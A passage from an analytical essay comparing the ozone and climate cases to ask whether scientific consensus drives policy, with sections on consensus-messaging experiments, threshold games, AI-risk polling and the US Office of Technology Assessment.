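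But the timing of DuPont's research suggests that the threat of regulation mattered a great deal. In 1987 the substitutes were still mostly a prospect, and producers complained that they had no affordable alternatives. Governments could reasonably hope, though, that the controls would cost less than industry said. That lowered the amount of scientific agreement they needed before acting, just as a cheap precaution needs less agreement than an expensive one.

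### Did consensus come first?

In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke criticizes a recent version of the story that evidence on ozone accumulated, scientists reached a consensus and political action followed. This version appears in the 2025 edition of a reference manual for American judges, which uses ozone to illustrate how science works. The manual dates the discovery of the ozone hole to eight years after Molina and Rowland's paper instead of eleven, which wrongly places it before the Vienna Convention.

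Pielke argues that governments acted while the science was becoming less certain, and he is right about the aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention. He also notes that when the EPA proposed rules to carry out the Montreal Protocol, it assumed that CFCs had nothing to do with the ozone hole. The agency evidently thought the case for controls was strong enough without linking CFCs to the hole.

Some of Pielke's evidence is weaker. He says the Academy's estimates fell steadily, from 15–18 percent in 1976 to 11–16 percent in 1979 and then lower. Jacobs, writing in *Physics Today* just after the 1979 report, gives 7.5 percent for 1976 and 16.5 percent for 1979. Jacobs's account is more likely to be right because it was written at the time. If it is, the estimate more than doubled before it fell, which would support Pielke's argument that the science was unstable but undermine the idea that the danger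 shrank as people studied it. The estimate had also risen again by 1986, before governments agreed to any worldwide controls.

Benedick gives the best reply to Pielke, although he was not answering him. He accepts that the science was uncertain, but he calls a common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution" among countries whose opening positions were incompatible. During Pielke's decade of action without consensus, from 1975 to 1985, governments adopted national limits, mainly on spray cans, and a convention with no controls. They agreed to the first expensive international measures only after they had a joint assessment.

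Benedick had reasons to think well of a process he helped to run, and the order of events doesn't prove that the assessment was necessary. The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position also became news between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Because all three changes came within two years and preceded a single treaty, nobody can say which of them governments could have done without. But Benedick and Pielke disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. Before the Protocol, scientists had reached a consensus on how CFCs destroy ozone, but not on how much they would destroy or whether they had caused the only large loss anyone had seen.

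## Why agreement on climate change did not bring timely action

By the early 2000s, climate scientists agreed on more than ozone scientists had in 1987. They agreed that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that these gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Yet climate policy moved much more slowly than ozone policy, which suggests that consensus alone is not enough to move governments. How badly governments did on climate change depends on what counts as acting in time.

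### A standard for "timely"

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set themselves the goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. By that standard, climate policy is timely if it cuts emissions early enough to meet those limits.

In its 2026 assessment, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP calls a breach of 1.5°C, the stricter Paris limit, "imminent and unavoidable". Even in its most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. To stay on that path, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent if all were kept.

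Warming can still be limited to 2°C, but it is projected to exceed that. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for 2100 as 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Delay also raises peak warming, by about 0.1°C for every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate.

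Some governments missed an easier target than the one they adopted in 2015, which may seem a harsh standard because they had already used up much of the time available. In the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, industrialised countries aimed to return their emissions to earlier levels by 2000. The United States was the first of them to ratify it, and by 2004 it was emitting 19 percent more carbon dioxide than in 1990.

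### Agreement and action since 1979

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the evidence for the US National Academy of Sciences. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. In 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research regularly, with governments approving the wording of its summaries.

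| Year | What the scientists concluded | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney panel: more carbon dioxide will change the climate | They agreed no international measures for 13 years |
| 1990 | IPCC: emissions will cause warming, but the warming so far could be natural | They signed the 1992 Convention, without binding limits |
| 1995 | IPCC: there is a "discernible human influence" on climate | The US Senate voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto; governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
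| 2001 | IPCC: greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | The United States rejected Kyoto |
| 2007 | IPCC: "very likely" | They failed to agree a binding successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen (2009) |
| 2013 | IPCC: humans are "extremely likely" to be the main cause | They adopted the Paris Agreement, with pledges that each country chooses (2015) |
| 2021 | IPCC: human influence on warming is "unequivocal" | They made pledges that fall short of the Paris limits; the United States left the agreement for a second time (2026) |

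Governments signed the Convention three years before the IPCC said it could detect any human influence on the climate. As with ozone, they didn't wait for proof before making a first, undemanding commitment. After 1995 the IPCC became surer of the cause with each report, but the treaties didn't become stricter to match. Kyoto set binding limits for industrialised countries, while Paris covers nearly every country but lets each decide how much to do.

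Scientists made much less progress in estimating how much the planet would warm than in establishing the cause. The Charney panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. In 2001 its projections of warming by the end of the century ran from 1.4 to 5.8°C, partly because nobody knew how much people would emit. To judge what a treaty was worth, a government would have needed a better estimate of future warming more than greater confidence about the cause.

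### What the consensus studies counted

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, made the first well-known count in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004). She read 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 that a database search for "global climate change" had returned. She checked whether each one accepted the IPCC's claim that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. Three quarters accepted it, explicitly or by implication (for instance, by studying the effects of such warming or ways to reduce it). None rejected it, and the remaining quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

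The figure of 97 percent comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), for which John Cook and colleagues had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About two thirds of the abstracts took no position on whether humans cause global warming, and 97.1 percent of the rest agreed that they do. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers, and got nearly the same result from those who replied.

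The main objection to the 97 percent figure is that it combines claims of different strength. An abstract counted as an endorsement if it merely implied that emissions contribute to warming, and only 64 abstracts stated that humans had caused more than half of it. The objection is correct about what the figure means, but it gives little reason to doubt that humans caused more than half of the warming. An abstract about crop yields doesn't need to divide up the causes of warming, and the IPCC had directly examined how much of it humans caused.

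Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry (2021) took a random sample of 3,000 from more than 88,000 climate papers published since 2012, and found four that were sceptical of human-caused climate change. They counted papers that took no position as part of the consensus to get their headline figure of more than 99 percent. That is a poor way to count, because taking no position isn't the same as agreeing, but the figure stays above 99 percent when those papers are left out.

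All three studies measure agreement about the cause of warming, not about how bad it will be or what governments should do. A senator could therefore accept the 97 percent figure and vote against Kyoto without contradiction.

### Cost and who pays it

Governments could phase out CFCs by replacing a small group of chemicals, but to cut carbon dioxide emissions they have to change how people generate power, travel, heat buildings and make steel. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that the perceived costs and benefits to the United States largely explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol struggled.

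The EPA estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. For Kyoto, Sunstein relies mainly on the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the most likely cost to the United States at $325 billion, within a range of $91 billion to $852 billion. The most influential studies found that the benefits to the country would be much smaller than the cost.

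By a rough calculation, Montreal looked like a far better bargain than Kyoto. The EPA's figures for Montreal imply a return of about $170 for each dollar spent. One influential estimate put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion. Even if Kyoto had prevented all climate change and Americans had received the entire benefit, the return on its $325 billion cost would have been only about $12 for each dollar.

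I would not lean on the $170, though.

It depends on counting deaths as far ahead as 2165 and weighting them nearly as heavily as deaths today. A later global estimate, which stops at 2060, puts Montreal's benefits at about $1.1 trillion and its costs at $235 billion, a return of roughly five to one. Economists who took an equally long view of climate change would have found larger benefits from preventing it. Sunstein endorses none of the figures. He claims only that officials at the time believed something like them, and the Senate's votes are consistent with that.

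In July 1997, a Senate resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or limit industrialised countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, yet the Senate had approved it unanimously. This suggests that senators minded special treatment for developing countries much more when the treaty was expensive.

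Kyoto also distributed its costs unevenly. Industrialised countries as a group promised to cut emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but economic and political changes had already lowered emissions in several of them. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions after economic collapse had already reduced them by 30 percent. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 8 percent after reunification had already lowered them by 10 percent. The United States had to cut by 7 percent while its emissions were growing. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the protocol would cost Americans more than the $217 billion it would cost the world as a whole, because countries with spare permits would profit from selling them.

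Although there was a consensus on the cause of warming, experts were also a long way from agreeing on what the remedy would cost. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, more than 20 times as much. Sunstein thinks the second figure was wildly inflated, but it got a lot of publicity.

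When Sunstein (2008) published a shorter version of the argument, Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that it underestimated how many more activities cause climate change and how much wider the response has to be. Magraw is right, but his point mostly supports Sunstein's argument, because that breadth is why the costs looked so high. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, pointed out that a cheaper policy would do little to change which countries benefit, so a country that expects little damage may still refuse to pay.

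Cost explains well the positions countries took in 1997, including Europe's, whose targets were easier to meet than they looked. It explains less well why the United States has left the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target.

### Organised doubt

Fossil fuel companies had a reason to make the science look less settled than it was. Grundmann names the Global Climate Coalition, the Western Fuels Association and the American Petroleum Institute among the groups that funded sceptical scientists to attack the IPCC's findings.

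*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) provides the best evidence that at least one company knew better. It compares the warming projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average they showed warming of 0.2°C per decade, about what independent scientists were projecting. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that about four fifths of the company's internal documents and research papers accepted human-caused warming, while about the same share of its newspaper advertorials expressed doubt. Critics objected that many of the advertorials came from Mobil before it merged with Exxon in 1999.

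These studies are good evidence of what Exxon knew, but they don't measure how the doubt affected policy. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, holds "deception and obstruction" by fossil fuel interests directly responsible, along with inaction by richer countries. But the Byrd–Hagel resolution was based on concerns about jobs, energy prices and the exemption for developing countries, not on doubts about warming. Industry's cost estimates may have influenced that vote more than its attacks on the science did.

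Chemical companies had also tried to cast doubt on the ozone science. A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". DuPont later changed sides, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. Coal companies have no comparable substitute to sell, so they have a reason to dispute the science for as long as they have coal to sell. Oil companies were less united. In May 1997, two months before the Senate's vote, John Browne of BP said the time to consider climate policy was when the link to greenhouse gases "cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof.

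### Party politics

In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. Scientists had grown more certain over the same decade, so a weakening consensus cannot explain the partisan split.

No senator from either party supported the treaty in the 1997 Senate vote, so partisan division cannot explain that result. It better explains what came later, when Democratic presidents joined climate agreements and Republican presidents left them. Donald Trump, who has called climate change a hoax, took the United States out of the Paris Agreement. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

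The split between American parties explains much less about emissions elsewhere. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes 32 percent of global fossil carbon dioxide emissions to China and projects that India's will grow by 4.4 percent this year. But Sunstein thought neither country was likely to accept limits if the United States refused them, so the American split may have had some influence abroad.

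### Leadership and framing

Grundmann argues that public pressure, especially in the United States, explains why governments acted faster on ozone than on climate change. He rejects the idea that climate policy was slow because scientists agreed too little or because the problem was too big. CFC producers also said for years that they had no affordable alternatives, he points out, and the alternatives reached the market once governments had forced the producers to act.

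During the ozone talks, American officials courted the press, and American scientists and environmentalists travelled abroad to argue for controls. They annoyed the British government so much that in April 1987 it asked the State Department to restrain them. Europeans ran no similar campaign in the United States over climate change. Grundmann suggests that European governments may have relied on the IPCC to persuade everyone.

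He thinks the IPCC's success made things worse. Its founders had concluded from ozone that a single agreed assessment moves governments. But scientists who worked on it became reluctant to go beyond the agreed text, and as a result few campaigned as Rowland had on ozone. When drafts leaked in December 1999, the leaders of one working group told its authors to answer reporters with "no comment". Sceptics, who were under no such restraint, faced a cautious common position in the press, where a committed opponent might have done better against them.

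Grundmann's most persuasive example is the negotiations at The Hague in 2000. By then the Europeans and Americans broadly agreed on the science, but the talks broke down over the remedy, including how far countries could use forests and emissions trading to meet their targets.

His press counts are weaker evidence than he thinks. Across four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001, he found 158 articles on the greenhouse effect in Germany's *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and 83 in the *New York Times*. But two of the conferences were in Germany. Around Kyoto, the most important of the four, the *Times* had 53 articles and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* had 50. The *Times* had published only eight on ozone in the weeks before the Montreal Protocol. The searches and periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but if press coverage determined policy, the Kyoto Protocol should have fared better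 in Washington than the Montreal Protocol did. Coverage also didn't reliably make the public more concerned. In the Gallup figures he cites, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming was 24 percent in 1997, the lowest of the five years he lists. He calls his lesson about the IPCC speculative, which seems right.

Framing may have mattered in a simpler way. *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't* (Moseman, 2010) quotes Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, who recalled that the hole sounded threatening, that people linked it to cancer, and that "no one was telling them to radically change their way of life". His last point is as much about how hard the change was as about framing, since a more frightening image of climate change would not make giving up a car as easy as giving up a spray can.

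### What the consensus did achieve

Agreement on the science was still useful, because governments would probably not have negotiated three climate treaties if they had disagreed about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. The treaties created regular reporting and a place to bargain. Projected warming has also fallen, from about 4°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement to about 2.8°C under the policies in place by 2025, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's view that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering the projection and in the growth of renewable energy.

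Some of the apparent progress comes from changes in method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. It attributed 0.1°C of the fall to updated methods and said the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 figure rose to 2.6°C, partly because UNEP raised its estimates of past emissions.

The change in the energy supply is more solid. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) reports that coal and oil use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

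The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil carbon dioxide emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the range as a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so emissions may not fall at all. Even if they do, it may not be a turning point, because part of the expected decline comes from the effect of the Iran conflict on oil.

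It is hard to say how much of this to credit to scientific agreement. In 2000, largely for environmental reasons, Germany began paying generous prices for solar power, which was then far too expensive to compete. That gave manufacturers a market, and Chinese firms then made panels cheap enough for countries with little interest in climate policy to buy them. China had its own reasons to build the industry, including exports and less dependence on imported fuel. The consensus probably helped most at the start, by giving a few willing governments a reason to pay for solar power before it was competitive.

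## Experiments on perceived consensus and on uncertainty

Ozone and climate change differ in cost, industry's interests and many other ways besides how much scientists agreed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of agreement. Experiments can come closer. Psychologists tell some people that nearly all climate scientists agree, then compare their views with those of people who weren't told. Economists have students pay to avoid a shared loss, and vary only what the students know about that loss. Neither kind of experiment involves governments.

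### Telling people that scientists agree

In a 2014 survey, only 12 percent of Americans put scientific agreement on climate change at 90 percent or higher. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested how learning the real figure affects people's views. In their "gateway belief model", people who learn that scientists agree become surer that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These changes then increase their support for action.

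The experiment surveyed 1,104 Americans online. At the start and end of the survey, participants estimated how many scientists agree, and rated their own beliefs, worry and support for action from 0 to 100. In between, each treatment group saw one of several versions of the consensus message, such as a plain sentence or a pie chart.

The message raised estimates of the consensus by 12.8 points compared with the control group, but its effects shrank at each later step. In the fitted model, each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.15 points more belief that humans cause climate change, and each extra point of that belief went with 0.08 points more support for action. The message's total effect on support, across all the paths in the model, works out to about half a point out of 100.

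The causal claim is also open to doubt because Van der Linden and colleagues randomised only the message. The later steps rest on correlations between changes in people's answers, and someone who gives a higher estimate of the consensus the second time may also tend to raise all their other answers.

Dan Kahan, a critic of consensus messages, also objected that years of publicity had barely changed what the public thought scientists believed, and that the message might backfire because people tend to interpret evidence to suit their politics. The experiment is evidence against a backfire, because Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, though partly because their initial estimates of scientific agreement were lower. It does less to answer the objection about publicity, since people outside a survey also hear opposing messages.

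A much larger test had similar results. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to a control message, the classic message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, or the classic message plus the statement that 88 percent agree climate change is a crisis. The table compares the classic message's effects with those implied by the 2015 model.

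| Outcome | United States, 2015 (points out of 100) | 27 countries, 2024 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 12.8 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.5 | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 standard deviations puts the average person who saw the message at about the 68th percentile of those who didn't. An effect of 0.02 puts them at the 51st, and the statistical test gave weak evidence that the message had no effect on support. Većkalov and colleagues also cite two earlier meta-analyses that found small effects of consensus messages on beliefs and worry. One of them also found that climate messages in general had no effect on support for action.

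The 27-country test has its own weaknesses. Participants were recruited through social media, two thirds had a university degree, and Lebanon's sample was nine people. Participants already put the consensus at 85 percent on average, which left little to correct, and they saw the message only once. But the American sample started with an estimate of 67 percent, and its support barely moved either.

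Also telling participants that 88 percent of experts see a crisis made no difference to their worry or support, perhaps because they had already guessed 84 percent. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent may be too low to convince people, because even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message. Neither version of the message included the number of experts who backed a particular policy, so the experiment did not test the effect of agreement about the remedy.

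*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reviews experiments in which people lowered their estimates of scientific consensus after reading material from sceptical organisations, reading news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or watching a video about a climate conspiracy. If raising perceived consensus hardly affects support for policy, lowering it may hardly affect support either. That would weaken the argument that organised doubt has slowed climate policy, unless dissent influences people more than agreement does.

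### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg instead ran experiments on whether people who all want to avoid a disaster will pay their share. In their *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), 500 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and another €20 set aside. Players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each to put into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost €15.

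Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 chips. Each player ends up with €32.50 if everyone contributes 15 chips, and €16 if nobody contributes. If the others contribute their share, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 return they give up, but makes everyone lose €15. Nobody gains by cheating, so the players only need to trust one another to aim for the same total.

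If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it. Holding it back still saves €0.95, so a selfish player will do that. The group would be better off if everyone contributed all 20 chips, because each player would then end up with €30. The benefit to a player of contributing a chip equals the saving from holding it back when the range is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips, so Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if the range was narrower than that and fail if it was wider.

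| Threshold | Value to a player of one more chip | What the ten groups achieved | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 (if it is the last one needed) | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None had any chance | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None had any chance | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance | 18% |

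The results fit the prediction well. The average threshold was the same in every version, but widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure. Players made non-binding pledges beforehand and broke them more often as the range widened.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) because of the payoffs. With the threshold fixed at 150 and everyone else paying, a player gains by contributing nothing only if the loss is below €5.25, so whether it is €10 or €20 makes no difference to what a selfish player should do.

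These games had a single round. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six. Each player had $40, and everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left if their group missed its target. Some groups knew the target was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or $108–132.

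When the target was known, 90 percent of groups reached $120. Among groups that stayed uncertain, 30 percent did, compared with 40 percent of those given the wide warning and 70 percent of those given the narrow one. With only ten groups in each condition, even the difference between 30 and 70 percent could easily be chance. Cooperation didn't collapse as it had in Germany. Groups with no warning still contributed $101 on average, while the prediction for groups of selfish players was about $11.

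For AI, the German results are discouraging. People who fear advanced AI can't say what level of capability would bring disaster, and sceptics doubt that any level would. A company deciding whether to build another, more powerful model can therefore reason, like a player with one chip, that this model probably won't be the one that crosses the threshold and that holding back is expensive. On this view, convincing everyone that the disaster would be terrible achieves little if nobody knows where the threshold is. Better evidence about its location could help, and so could penalties for going ahead. Barrett and Dannenberg favour penalties where the threshold stays uncertain, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

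The analogy has limits. All the players in a group knew the same range, and it was correct. In a real dispute, some people would believe an expert who gave a narrow range and others would believe one who said there was no threshold. The games also had no authority that could make players pay, so they are a better model of bargaining between countries than of one government regulating its own companies.

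### How people respond to warnings about AI

The evidence on AI is thinner. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find ones that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18–24-year-olds. For the two strongest themes, messages about a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus.

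The method only ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure whether any of them would get people to sign anything, so even the message in last place could persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out what works, but they interpret the ranking more confidently than the evidence supports.

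In September 2026, the research firm Public First conducted a poll for POLITICO asking people in six countries whether employees of AI laboratories really believe that AI will "kill us all" or are using the claim as marketing (Dima 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*). In all six countries, people leaned towards thinking the warnings were sincere. Americans who had voted for Donald Trump were more likely than those who had voted for Kamala Harris to call them marketing.

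However, a researcher can sincerely believe something false, and the question didn't cover whether the employees were right or whether other experts agreed with them.

According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Public First polled over 2,000 people in each country between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Between 45 and 51 percent wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and 31 to 40 percent wanted to continue it. Between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including an average of 12 percent who thought this almost certain.

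Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes the American results to mean that people believe what AI leaders are telling them. This is plausible because Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all just backed a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing concern in Britain after a week of warnings. But a single poll taken after the warnings can't show what they changed. Trippenbach and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that, in various polls, about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, but the figures don't suggest a large change in opinion. AI had also been involved in hacking incidents that summer, which could have worried people even without the experts' warnings.

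Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Dima, considers fear of AI an ordinary technology panic and expects it to fade as people gain experience with AI. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. Experience may reduce fear, but the poll can't show that it does, because people may avoid AI out of distrust.

### From opinion to law

Even if a message about expert agreement did persuade people to support action, it might not produce a law. The Americans in the 2015 experiment already rated their support for public action on climate change at 75 out of 100 before they saw any message, yet the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Low public support, at least as surveys measure it, was not the main obstacle.

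One reason is that a survey answer doesn't commit people to anything. They can support action without accepting a higher fuel bill, or support a pause in AI without deciding who should enforce it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Many quite different proposed laws would fit that preference.

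Another is that voters may care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues describe surveys from June 2025 in which people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians risk little by ignoring an opinion that won't change anyone's vote. Even voters who do care about AI may not know whom to vote for. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

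Politicians sometimes cite the warnings themselves. topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued in September 2026 that if the people developing the technology are clear, "then we should be too". She was responding to what insiders had said, which is closer to the route Haas describes than anything in these experiments. His experts persuade officials rather than the public, so the tiny effects of consensus messages on public support aren't evidence against his theory. An experimental test of it would have to vary what legislators or their staff hear from experts, then measure how the legislators vote.

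## The Office of Technology Assessment and how legislatures take in expert advice

Expert agreement can't influence legislators who don't know about it or can't tell which claims it covers. Ministers usually have specialists on staff to explain the science, but a member of the US Congress may hear from a chemist, a manufacturer and a campaigner and have only a couple of aides to help work out whose figures to believe. From the early 1970s until 1995, Congress had its own agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

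### How OTA worked

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's objection that committees took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 therefore created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose legal purpose included the early warning that precaution requires: it was to give Congress "early indications" of the likely benefits and harms of new technology.

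A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA. Each party held half the seats, whatever its strength in Congress, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. OTA could begin a study at the request of the board or a committee chair, or when its director proposed one after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member had to request a study through the chair, and ordinary members had no right to request one.

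OTA's staff planned each study with a panel of outside advisers and hired contractors for the specialist parts. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the finished report went to the committee that had asked for it. The law allowed OTA to publish its reports, with exceptions for national security and other material the board decided to withhold. The process could take 18 months or more.

The agency was small. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143. It produced about 750 publications, including background papers and case studies as well as full assessments.

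### Options instead of recommendations

OTA described what each policy would probably do, but did not tell Congress which to choose. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral in order to survive. A president's adviser works for one person and gains by helping that person win, whereas OTA depended on members of both parties in two chambers. Any report that took sides would have made enemies among the people who voted on OTA's budget.

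OTA faced accusations of bias early on. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro accused it of producing studies that always matched the views of Senator Edward Kennedy. By 1984 even the conservative Heritage Foundation, in a paper that also accused OTA of bias, said that it performed an important function and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of Congress's other agencies. This fits Bimber's argument, although the quality of OTA's work could also explain the praise.

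The format also changed what Congress needed from experts. Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted OTA with the National Academies, whose panels generally try to agree on a recommendation. He wrote in 2006 that many members of Congress want to know the advantages and drawbacks of each option rather than be told what to do. An agency that provides this can be useful when experts disagree, because it can explain the dispute and what each policy would achieve if either side were right. A government that compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes needs this information more than it needs a unanimous panel.

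### What a report gave Congress

In 1980 Congress considered a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, to commercial explosives. After a bombing, investigators could in theory recover the markers from the debris and trace the explosive to its buyer. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes the dispute that followed. Manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and wouldn't work. Police forces, airport safety officials and weapons engineers each had part of the evidence, and some of it conflicted. Members needed to know whether the markers would survive an explosion, whether they would help investigators and how much the system would cost.

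OTA analysed the existing evidence. It concluded that taggants could help the police but found real concerns about their safety and the cost of tracing. It then set out the policies Congress could adopt and the drawbacks of each. Congress decided not to require taggants.

According to The New Republic, the report meant that members did not have to take the manufacturers' word for it. That is a benefit, but the manufacturers still got the result they had lobbied for, so the case can't show that OTA changed the decision. Both sides could find arguments in the report, so Congress could also have cited it to justify passing the bill.

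A second case is better evidence of OTA's influence. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to find out who was leaking classified information. OTA concluded that the machines could detect signs of stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. That unreliability matters a great deal when an agency tests its whole staff. If 10 of 1,000 employees are leaking, and a polygraph correctly identifies 90 percent of the leakers and 90 percent of the innocent, it will flag nine leakers and 99 innocent people.

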